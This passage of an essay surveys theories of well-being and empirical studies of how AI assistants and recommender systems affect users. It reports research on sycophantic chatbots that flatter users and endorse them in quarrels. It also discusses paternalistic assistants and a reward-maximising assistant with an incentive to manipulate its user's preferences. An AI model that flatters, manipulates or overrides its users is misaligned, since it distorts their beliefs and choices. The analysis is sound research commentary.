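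The second version appeals to John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people will always disagree about what makes a life good, because the evidence is complex and hard to weigh. On his view, reasonable citizens recognise this and do not impose their own full account of the good on others. An Aristotelian machine might impose such an account. The difficulty already arises in attempts to score AI systems by how well they promote flourishing. The scoring questions in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) include whether an answer embodies "love, truth, human dignity, and responsible stewardship", and whether it strongly encourages users to act in line with a given dimension of flourishing. Some users would welcome that encouragement, but others would think a machine should not give it.

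Sparks and Wright reply that nobody wants a machine to assist with harmful ends, so it must have some conception of the human good. They admit this argument is not enough, because a thinner conception might do. On a view like Mill's, the machine would defer to people about what is good for them unless their decisions would harm others by damaging interests that rights protect and that are essential to human well-being. They concede even this view is not fully compatible with Rawls's position. They also think an equally thin version of Aristotelianism might differ little from Mill's liberalism or Kant's.

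The thin account answers much of the objection from paternalism by giving up most of what distinguished the Aristotelian machine. A Millian machine would help Ebenezer earn as much as he liked, as long as he harmed nobody else, and would let Sherlock go on using drugs. It would not try to improve Carnegie's feelings or educate Emma unless they asked. It would still need to learn which things seriously harm people, which requires some knowledge of the good, but much less than working out the best life for each person.

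Wright's *Rightful Machines* uses Kant to make a similar proposal. He argues that machines should first follow duties of right, which everyone could accept, and leave aside duties of virtue, which people dispute in particular cases. Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Tasioulas objects to this general strategy because respect for disagreement is itself an ethical idea, so nobody can use it to avoid taking a stand on ethics. He is right, but designers can still choose a stand that more people share. Many people who disagree about whether Ebenezer is living badly can agree that his assistant should not help him commit fraud.

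A designer could also avoid choosing between theories of well-being. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes AI that actively supports human flourishing, which it treats as the product of many interacting elements, including the satisfaction of desires and objective goods. This is sensible when the elements support one another. But Ebenezer has what he wants and lacks friends, so a designer who counts both desire satisfaction and friendship still has to decide which matters more.

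### More than one good evening

Both machines might be wrong to look for a single best option. Tasioulas holds that well-being has several elements, such as achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and that people often can't measure them against each other. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but there may be no single best profession for them, only a few that are no worse than the others. In such cases he sees a reason to let people decide for themselves, because they express and develop their characters by choosing. He also thinks well-being consists mainly of taking part successfully in worthwhile pursuits, so a government could not make everyone's life go well by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. In a 2024 white paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he and the classicist Josiah Ober argue that Aristotle offers the most compelling framework for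 AI ethics, so an Aristotelian need not believe that a machine should rank every option.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and proposes modelling this in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health or beauty, then weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and finally decides. When the evaluations can't be weighed against each other, the person has no preference between the options, but a machine that represents every preference with a single number will assign them one anyway. The worker, for example, might rate the class higher for learning and the overtime higher for security, and never find either better overall.

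They also argue that designers cannot simply aim to satisfy a person's long-term preferences, because preferences change. Some changes come from learning, and a machine could anticipate them by asking what the person would want if better informed. Others come from drift, oppression or a deliberate decision to live differently, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones need be better informed. A machine that tried to satisfy preferences might also gain by changing them. For example, an assistant that earned more reward for simple requests than for hard ones, and tried to maximise its total reward over time, would have an incentive to persuade its user to make simple requests.

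Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest building general-purpose assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would learn a user's preferences but treat them as uncertain and not assume they carry over from one setting to another. It would recognise that some choices are hard and help the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would respect the values behind a request, let them develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think existing training methods already work somewhat like this. When people compare two answers from a chatbot, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, and seldom which would satisfy their own preferences overall.

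On this view, the worker's assistant would explain what the class could lead to and what the overtime pays, perhaps mention that the worker has talked about wanting a qualification, and leave the decision to the worker. This is better than secretly steering the worker towards the class or the overtime, and it doesn't require a complete theory of the good. But the assistant still has to decide which facts to mention, and it could hardly do that without some idea of what matters in a life. Ebenezer's case is harder because his values and preferences agree. One good human assistant might keep finding him investments, while another might ask when he last saw his nephew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide collectively which of these assistants a machine should resemble.

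## Do people choose the AI behaviour that benefits them?

Letting people try several assistants and keep the one they like would show which is better if people liked the assistants that were good for them. Researchers have begun to test this by comparing users' choices or ratings with some measure of how the users fared. Each measure depends on an assumption about what is good for people.

When people favour an assistant that seems to leave them worse off, three explanations are likely. They may not know how it affects them. They may know and think they should use something else, but give in anyway, as Sherlock does with his drug. Or they may care more about what the assistant gives them than about what the researchers measured, in which case they are not mistaken by their own standards.

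### Choosing to be flattered

AI chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies of its effects on 3,075 participants. They registered their plans before collecting the data. They gave the same model, GPT-4o, different instructions. A flattering version supported the user's views, a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version raised counterarguments.

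In one study, 500 American adults briefly discussed a personal problem with all three versions, labelled only A, B and C, and picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

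Another study followed 1,364 new participants for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the three versions or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. People with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version. The difference is small, about 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattered group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

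Because the two studies had different participants, they do not show that people who choose flattery are worse off for using it. Suppose the 54.6 per cent who would choose the flattering version became 0.1 points more satisfied with it, and everyone else became 0.54 points less satisfied. The average would still fall by 0.19. Researchers could test for this by asking people which version they want, assigning them one at random regardless, and looking separately at those who wanted flattery.

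Whether flattery did any harm also depends on the theory of well-being. The flattered group was less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group. This matters most to a desire theorist, because satisfaction is a person's own judgement of whether their social life is going as they want. An objective list theorist would care about the friendships themselves, and the flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt about as well understood by those people. The chatbot may have made them less satisfied by raising their standards. A hedonist would look at moods, which did not differ between the groups over the three weeks, although people felt better straight after talking to the flattering version.

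Ignorance could easily explain the choices, since nobody can foresee a slight change over several weeks from a few minutes of conversation. But wanting to feel understood is a sensible reason to choose a chatbot, and some people might accept a slightly less satisfying social life in return. We can't tell whether weakness of will also affected the choices, because the researchers did not ask people which version they thought they *should* use. In a separate study, 228 people said they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI. People may therefore end up choosing a chatbot for a different reason than the one they first went to it for.

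### Feeling in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people's quarrels. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. Afterwards, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25 per cent higher than the other group. They were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher, and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

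In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in quarrels from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The effects were larger. In one experiment, people who read an endorsing reply felt 62 per cent more in the right and were 28 per cent less willing to make amends. In the other, the figures were 43 and 21 per cent.

These figures compare flattery with criticism. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable". Without a neutral chatbot, we can't tell how much flattery raised people's confidence and how much criticism lowered it. Users may also have liked the flattering chatbot mainly because the critical one was unpleasant. In the experiment about real conflicts,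 the researchers asked for ambiguous cases, so some participants who thought they were in the right may have been correct.

Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome. This fits an objective list theory that counts friendship as a good, or Aristotle's view that acting well is part of living well. But an apology may benefit the person who receives it more than the person who makes it, and someone whose friend has treated them badly might be better off ending the friendship. On a desire theory, whether repair is good for the participants depends first on whether they hoped to keep the relationship.

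Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it had instructions to take their side. This is some direct evidence that, in Bernheim's terms, they misunderstood what they were getting. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this misunderstanding in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot, and showed some of them a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it again by less than 0.2 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

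People who understood the warning may still not have recognised the flattery, because a general warning does not tell someone that the chatbot is flattering them at this moment, and people often think that such warnings apply to others. As with the course on compound interest, people can receive information without being able to use it. The warning's failure to put more people off is therefore only weak evidence that they like flattery even when they recognise it. A better test would show people a flattering and a critical reply to their own story, explain how each was produced, and let them choose.

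### When less flattery makes little difference

Users can rate a more accurate chatbot lower without any evidence that preferring a less accurate one leaves them worse off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of a chatbot. They first tested each one on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. A version instructed to put accuracy first got 81.9 per cent right, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent, and a strongly flattering version 8.7 per cent. They then randomly assigned about 400 people to the four versions. Half discussed political topics and half got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

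However, the final emails did not differ detectably in quality, although with about 50 people in each group the study could have missed a modest difference. A good email is useful on almost any theory of well-being, so the people helped by a more flattering version apparently lost nothing by it. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself might still favour the accurate version. But the accuracy scores come from the factual test, and the political topics had no agreed right answers, so we don't know whether anyone came away with more false beliefs. Users may simply value courtesy and accept some inaccuracy to get it.

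*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports more encouraging results. An ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but its advice made people's decisions more accurate on average where there was a correct answer. The experiment also found little evidence that users' choices would push companies towards more harmful flattery. Benefit here means judging correctly, which helps people pursue almost any goal. The paper acknowledges that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, as in politics or conflicts between groups.

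### Approving of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude, rather than experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to behave in a certain way. Some of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They searched for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, leading them to make value judgements that are not really their own, or leading them to act against their values.

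A small AI model removed conversations with no bearing on these risks, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the risk of false belief was rated severe if a user suspected a government plot and Claude confirmed it. The risk to a user's own judgement was rated moderate if they regularly asked Claude to decide whether they were a good person. False belief was the most common severe risk, found in 0.076 per cent of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

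Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". The figure is therefore little evidence of how well the model separated mild from moderate, which is where the researchers put their cutoff. The ratings also measure potential rather than actual harm, and someone who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship may get exactly what they wanted to say. Nobody knows whether these users would have liked a more cautious answer even better, or whether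 people who click the buttons resemble those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Users who had acted on false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted against their own values gave fewer. Some of the second group had sent messages written by Claude and complained that "it wasn't me". The researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected and are weak evidence that people withdraw their approval once they recognise the harm.

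The standard of benefit here is close to the informed-desire theory, with an emphasis on autonomy. A person does well by seeing their situation accurately and acting on values that are their own, whatever they are. Ebenezer would count as doing well if he knew the facts and his love of money was his own. By this standard, a user who approves of a conversation that left them with a false belief is clearly choosing in ignorance. The users who let Claude make their decisions are harder to interpret. Some may have thought they ought to decide for themselves but found it easier not to. Others may have been glad to hand the decision over, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

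### Learning with AI

In education, researchers can measure benefit more objectively by testing what students know without the AI. In *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig et al., 2025), 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England studied two passages, using a chatbot, taking notes or doing both. Three days later, they understood and remembered a passage better if they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than if they had used the chatbot alone. Yet most preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful.

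This shows that pupils' preferences were a poor guide to which method would teach them more. It does not show that the chatbot made them learn less than they would have from reading alone, because Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read. If knowledge is good in itself, or leads to better exam results and jobs, most of the pupils preferred the worse option. Some were probably mistaken about which method worked better. But many said that notes helped them remember, and that the chatbot made difficult material easier to follow. These pupils may have understood the trade-off fairly well and preferred the easier method because they either cared little about remembering the passage or found the effort hard to face.

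In an experiment at Middlebury College in the United States, students tended to choose what benefited them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI. About 70 per cent of that group used it, and 88 per cent of the users found it helpful. The group with access enjoyed the work more. On a test a week later, without AI, it scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 50 per cent. That gain of 0.21 standard deviations is about as large as the loss of social satisfaction in the three-week study of flattery. Both a hedonist and someone who values knowledge could say that access to AI benefited the students.

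The students who had used AI also estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those without it overestimated the effect. This gives some support to Mill's view that we should consult people with experience. But the benefit seemed to depend on how students used the AI. Most asked it to explain things, and they still did better a week later. About 9 per cent of users mainly had it write for them. They submitted better essays on the day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had access. This group probably had only about seven people, and students decided for themselves how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the result.

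Other trials suggest that AI help can leave people less able to work alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48 per cent, but they then scored 17 per cent lower than other students on an exam without it. A student who judged the AI by their practice scores would have been misled. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people, in which those who had received AI help did worse and gave up more often once they had to work alone.

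Students sometimes prefer AI help that takes more effort. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports what students said they liked about AI tools their teachers had designed. Of the 1,414 who gave an informative answer, almost half mentioned extra practice and only 14.5 per cent mentioned saving time. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 65.6 per cent of 330 students said they would most like a tutor to give them hints so that they could keep thinking, and only 3 per cent wanted the answer.

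At Middlebury, by contrast, 29 per cent of the students with access to AI asked it to draft text for them. These were different students from those who asked for hints in a survey, and they were doing a different task, so weakness of will is a less natural explanation than it would be if the same students had done both. A student who wants to master mathematics may not care much about learning to write an essay on gene editing.

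## How do AI designers estimate benefit from users' behaviour?

Companies that run chatbots and video sites record clicks, likes and viewing time, known in the industry as engagement, and most recommender systems choose what to show by predicting it. The companies seldom test what their users remember a week later or how they get on with their friends. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate from users' behaviour how much a service is worth to them. Each group has to assume something about how behaviour relates to benefit.

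### The state of mind behind a click

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart pantry" whose makers want it to learn what you prefer, so it records what you eat and orders more of it. You never run out of milk. But you can't stop eating Doritos once they are in front of you, so you used to keep only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large ones, because it has learned only what you will eat.

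Estimating benefit from behaviour has been called an inversion problem, because a designer has data only on behaviour and must work backwards to a mental state. A submarine's crew do something similar with sonar. They measure how long a sound takes to return and convert this into a distance, using their knowledge of how the water's temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Without a comparable theory of how people's wishes lead to their actions, more data will improve predictions of behaviour but won't reveal the wishes.

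The problem also affects software that learns to read X-rays by copying radiologists. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and the software learns these errors along with their expertise. A designer who knew how long each radiologist had been working could correct for tiredness, and could sometimes check the result against how the patient's illness developed. It is much harder to find out afterwards how much good a social media post did.

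Three of these researchers had already modelled the problem for social media. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a user who looks at one post after another. After each post, there is a probability p that an impulsive "system 1" carries the user on to the next. Otherwise a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 remains interested after each post with probability q, and once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it. The user therefore sees an average of 1/(1 − q) posts while interested and p/(1 − p) more on impulse. If a post is worth v to an interested user, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, the visit is worth

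v/(1 − q) − W[1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)].

Suppose v is 3, W is 1, and the user stays interested for 5 posts on average. If p is 0.5, the user sees 6 posts and gains 15 − 6 = 9. If the site switches to more compulsive posts and p rises to 0.9, the user sees 14 posts and gains only 1. If the site instead finds better posts, so that the user stays interested for 13, the user also sees 14 posts but gains 25. If p rose to 0.95, visits would leave the user worse off, and the company would see engagement climb until system 2 stopped opening the site.

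This model assumes that the preferences of system 2 are the person's real ones. The length of a visit doesn't reveal them, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies also collect data on how their content affects users. They did not test this theoretical argument against how real users fared. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues later urged designers in general to account for psychological biases. Rawat and Rust describe related work on inattention, in which researchers assume that gathering information takes mental effort and look for the goal that would explain people's choices given that effort.

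### One trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to estimate how much each kind of behaviour reveals about whether a user values an item. They treated this as a yes-or-no fact that the designer can't observe directly. The designer picks one behaviour, the "anchor", whose connection with value seems clear enough to assume. For Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They advised against using the "favourite" button as the anchor, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

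Suppose Twitter wants to know how likely users are to value a notification if they reply to the tweet. The first step is to estimate how often users value the notifications they click on. Milli and colleagues did this by comparing notifications sent at random with those an algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users click on 8 per cent of the random notifications and 10 per cent of the chosen ones, they must click on 12 per cent of those they value. So 60 per cent of their clicks on chosen notifications are on ones they value.

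Out of 10,000 clicked notifications, users therefore value 6,000 and don't value 4,000. If they press "See less often" on 400, all of these must be among the 4,000, so they press it on 10 per cent of the clicked notifications they don't value. Suppose they also reply to 1,000 of the 10,000, and press "See less often" on 10 of those. If they press it at the same 10 per cent rate on notifications they reply to but don't value, there are 100 such notifications, and they value the other 900. The probability that users value a notification they reply to is therefore 90 per cent.

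In symbols, let V be 1 if the user values the notification, and let C, B and A be 1 if the user clicks on it, replies, and presses the button. Since nobody presses the button when V is 1,

P(A=1 | B=1, C=1) = P(A=1 | V=0, C=1) × P(V=0 | B=1, C=1).

Rearranging gives

P(V=1 | B=1, C=1) = 1 − P(A=1 | B=1, C=1) / P(A=1 | V=0, C=1) = 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9.

This calculation relies on two independence assumptions. The first, which Milli and colleagues call "one-sided conditional independence", is that once someone has pressed the button, whether they clicked first reveals nothing more about whether they value the notification. This is true if people never press the button on something they value. The second is that among people who click on a notification they don't value, those who reply are as likely to press the button as those who don't reply. This could easily be false, because someone who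 replies in anger may get nothing of value from the tweet and still want to go on arguing. If people who replied without valuing the notification pressed the button only 5 per cent of the time, the 10 presses would represent 200 such replies, and the answer would fall to 80 per cent.

Milli and colleagues applied the full method to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. They estimated that the probability that a user valued a notification was 0.65 if the user clicked on it, 0.77 if they watched a video in the tweet, 0.84 if they followed a link and 0.93 if they replied.

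The researchers judged the model by whether such figures made sense. An earlier version gave 0.32 for a click and 0.57 for a reply, and implied that most kinds of engagement were signs that users did *not* value the notification. The researchers then realised that people often open a notification to find out whether they want to see less of its kind, and changed the model to account for this. The change is reasonable, but because they revised the model until it fit their expectations, the fit is only weak evidence that the model is right. They list better tests, such as comparing the estimates with users' survey answers, or checking whether users complain or leave once the estimates guide recommendations. Even a model that passed these tests would show only what users want to see, which may not be good for them, since people can waste an evening on tweets they would never ask to see less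 often.

Later research has at least compared engagement with what users say. Lerman (2026) reports in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that Milli and others found that ranking posts by engagement can amplify divisive content and make users less satisfied. Lerman recommends measuring behaviour, considered preferences and well-being separately.

### Coming back

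People can spend an hour on a website without meaning to, but returning to it the following week is more likely to be a decision. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this difference to separate impulse from lasting value. They ignore how long a visit lasts and model how often the person visits:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′))].

Here λ(t) is the rate of visits at time t, μ is the person's usual rate, and the sum runs over all past visits t′. Each past visit leads to an average of α₁ more visits through impulse and α₂ more because it was useful, and both averages depend on what the person saw. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade. The crucial assumption is that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

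Suppose time is measured in days, β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1, and both αs are 0.25. Just after a visit, impulse raises the rate by 1 visit a day and usefulness raises it by 0.25. A day later, impulse adds 0.02 and usefulness adds 0.09. Both effects eventually produce the same number of extra visits, so designers need the timing of visits to tell them apart.

Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Meta, proved that enough data on visits would identify both effects if they fade at different rates, the person sees sufficiently varied items, and what the service shows does not depend on when the person visited before. The last condition is hard to meet because most recommender systems learn from every visit.

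In tests on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes, the method recovered the true values with enough data, except when impulse and usefulness faded at the same rate. Choosing items by their estimated usefulness gave the simulated users as much value as possible. Choosing by usefulness and impulse combined, as a stand-in for engagement, gave them little more than half as much when impulse and usefulness conflicted even slightly. The simulation shows that the calculation works if its assumptions are true, but it can't show that real people return to what is good for them.

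The model deliberately leaves out long-term addiction, so someone who has visited a gambling site every morning for years would seem to be getting lasting value from it. The model can also underestimate benefit, since someone who finds a good job through a website may have no reason to return. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that users who benefit more tend to stay longer, and they expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide to benefit than engagement. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) continues this work by distinguishing what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests.

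Researchers at Netflix have been more cautious about what retention implies. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of two million American subscribers among about 7,000 films and series. They estimated that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix recommended whatever was most popular, and by 4 per cent if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. They checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how often Netflix recommended different categories. Its predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch.

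This is a much stronger test than a simulation, but it only tests predictions of viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues say that higher retention should partly reflect greater benefit to consumers, but they decline to make precise claims about how much users gain. A recommendation could raise engagement by helping someone find a film they would have loved anyway or just by showing them another episode, and the effects on their welfare could be very different. All but one of the researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the other had been a paid contractor, so they had no obvious motive to understate the benefits.

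### Inferring motives with a language model

The methods described so far start with a few kinds of behaviour and a formula. A language model can instead read a detailed record of what someone does all day and suggest why they do it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for personal AI assistants in *Behavior Latticing*. They give the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to master the subject. An assistant that learned only from her behaviour would offer to do more of her homework.

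Their system builds its account of a person in layers:

1. Software takes screenshots as the person uses a computer, and a language model turns them into factual observations, such as that the person rewrote a paragraph three times.
2. At the end of each day, a second model looks for observations that conflict, recur or seem to share a motive. It groups them and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group.
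3. The same model then groups the insights from different days in the same way, to find motives that persist and separate them from those that belong to one setting.

An observation can belong to several groups, and its meaning may depend on the group. Someone busy with administrative tasks may tend to take on too much if they have just volunteered for more, or may be procrastinating if they have more important tasks unfinished. Every insight stays linked to the observations that support it. In one example, a researcher called Amy asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretical, then rejects the result as "too pretentious". The model infers that she wants to seem sophisticated but worries about being inaccessible.

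The method assumes that a language model can recognise a motive from a pattern of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such inferences require assumptions about people. Here, those assumptions come from the model's training and from the instructions to look for tensions and motives. Nobody has written them as equations, so they are harder to examine than β₁ and β₂ in the return-visit model.

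In the first evaluation, nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days. They then rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3, some from this system and some from an existing one that mostly reports facts and preferences. The new system's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the existing system's. For accuracy, the new system averaged 1.30 and the existing one 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth did not reduce accuracy, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But 174 ratings from nine people are too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy, and some loss would be unsurprising in a system that guesses at motives.

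People are also poor judges of whether a description of their personality is specifically about them. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality sketch, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. One participant in the new study said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the system's conclusions. This might be true. A good test would be to mix the system's insights about each participant with some about other people and see whether participants could tell which were theirs.

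Some of the errors concerned what was good for the person. The system flagged as a problem that one participant's cooking with friends took time away from research. He agreed that it did, but did not consider it a problem. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he asked. The observations could show that the two activities competed for his time, but not that research should come first. To judge that, the system would have needed to know what each contributed to his life and how much those contributions mattered. Another participant said that several insights described only who she was during spring break, when the software had recorded her.

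Zhao and colleagues then used the insights to guide an AI agent called Dawn, which they tested with 12 other people. The software recorded each person for at least four days. It used the first three days to form insights and the last to find tasks the agent could help with. For each task, people rated actions proposed by Dawn and by a version that was given information about the task but not about their motives. One participant had to write a report on AI and social media, and seemed to switch to browsing whenever the work felt uncertain. Dawn proposed dividing the work into small steps with planned breaks, while the other version proposed drafting an outline.

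The participants rated 140 proposals for 35 tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 on average for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the other version's, a statistically significant difference. Both sets scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. The agents tried to carry out a sample of the proposals and completed 72 per cent of them, and people rated the quality slightly below the middle of the scale.

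These results are all users' own ratings, which measure whether people endorse an insight or a proposal. Endorsement is some evidence of benefit, since people know things about their needs that screenshots don't show. But the pupils who found a chatbot more helpful than taking notes learned less with it. Someone may also agree that planned breaks would meet a deep need and then not take them. To find out whether Dawn helps, researchers could randomly assign each person to one version for a term and record whether they finished their work, learned more or felt less anxious.

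Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could become paternalistic or be used for surveillance, and suggest letting users edit its proposals. For example, if a worker keeps accepting overtime but also reads about evening classes late at night, the assistant might infer that the worker wants to study and is afraid to refuse the manager. The worker could correct this if they were accepting the overtime because of a debt.

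### Recommending only what is worth the trip

A bad film recommendation wastes little effort if you stop watching early, but a bad restaurant recommendation can also waste a trip across town. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, therefore subtract the cost of travel from the value of the activity. They propose two rules for when a system should recommend a place. One requires a high enough probability that this net value will be positive. The other requires the user's expected regret at missing a better option to stay within a set limit. If no place passes, the system recommends nothing and leaves the user to choose.

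Suppose a system estimates the value of a place as V and the cost of reaching it as C, with an uncertainty of σ. The probability that the trip is worthwhile is then approximately Φ((V − C)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, let a distant restaurant have a value of 0.8 and a cost of 0.7, let a nearby café have a value of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, and let σ be 0.5. A system that ranked places by value alone would recommend the restaurant, but the trip there has only a 58 per cent chance of being worthwhile, compared with 79 per cent for the café. If the system required at least 60 per cent, it would recommend the café. A regret limit of 0.2 would give the same result, because value minus cost is 0.4 for the café and 0.1 for the restaurant, so the expected regret from choosing the restaurant is 0.3.

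Uğurel and Yabe tested these rules on 250 simulated travellers in a simulated city. The travellers differed in personality, income and how they made decisions, and the system learned their tastes from feedback they gave after each outing. The average outing was worth 0.052 without recommendations, 0.089 with ordinary ones and 0.242 under the regret rule. A system with perfect knowledge of the travellers' preferences achieved 0.377, so the regret rule closed about half the gap between ordinary recommendations and perfect knowledge. Ordinary recommendations left 39.7 per cent of travellers worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. The regret rule reduced this to 31.3 per cent, a fall of about a fifth, although Uğurel and Yabe report a fall of roughly 30 per cent in their conclusion.

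A simulation lets researchers see what would have happened to the same traveller without the recommendation. They also know exactly how much each outing was worth because they wrote the formula for it, whereas with real people they would have to find this out. Uğurel and Yabe's formula covers enjoyment, time and money, which may be enough for choosing a café. It would undervalue a long walk to a park, because all the simulated travellers go by car and treat the journey only as a drawback.

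### Writing an account of the good into training

A developer can also write down how an AI system should treat people's well-being and train the system to follow that description, without estimating anything from users' behaviour. In one method, a model criticises its own answers against a set of written principles, and the developer uses the results as training data. *Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers have mostly used such methods to prevent harm and could also use them to promote flourishing. It compares this focus on harm with psychology, which concentrated on mental illness for most of the twentieth century and only later studied what makes lives go well.

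*Positive Alignment* tries to avoid paternalism by making flourishing "user-authored". Some users might choose a system that only follows instructions, and others might authorise one to hold them to their long-term goals. Letting users choose would suit Sherlock, who wants help to stop using a drug, but it would not help Ebenezer, who would choose the system that made him richest. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not claim a full solution, so there is no trained system yet whose effects on users anyone could measure.

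Developers have already published norms of this kind. In the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to an informed-preference standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2025, discourages behaviour that could contribute to users' isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That norm is based on the platitude that people generally need other people, which is the sort Hausman recommends using.

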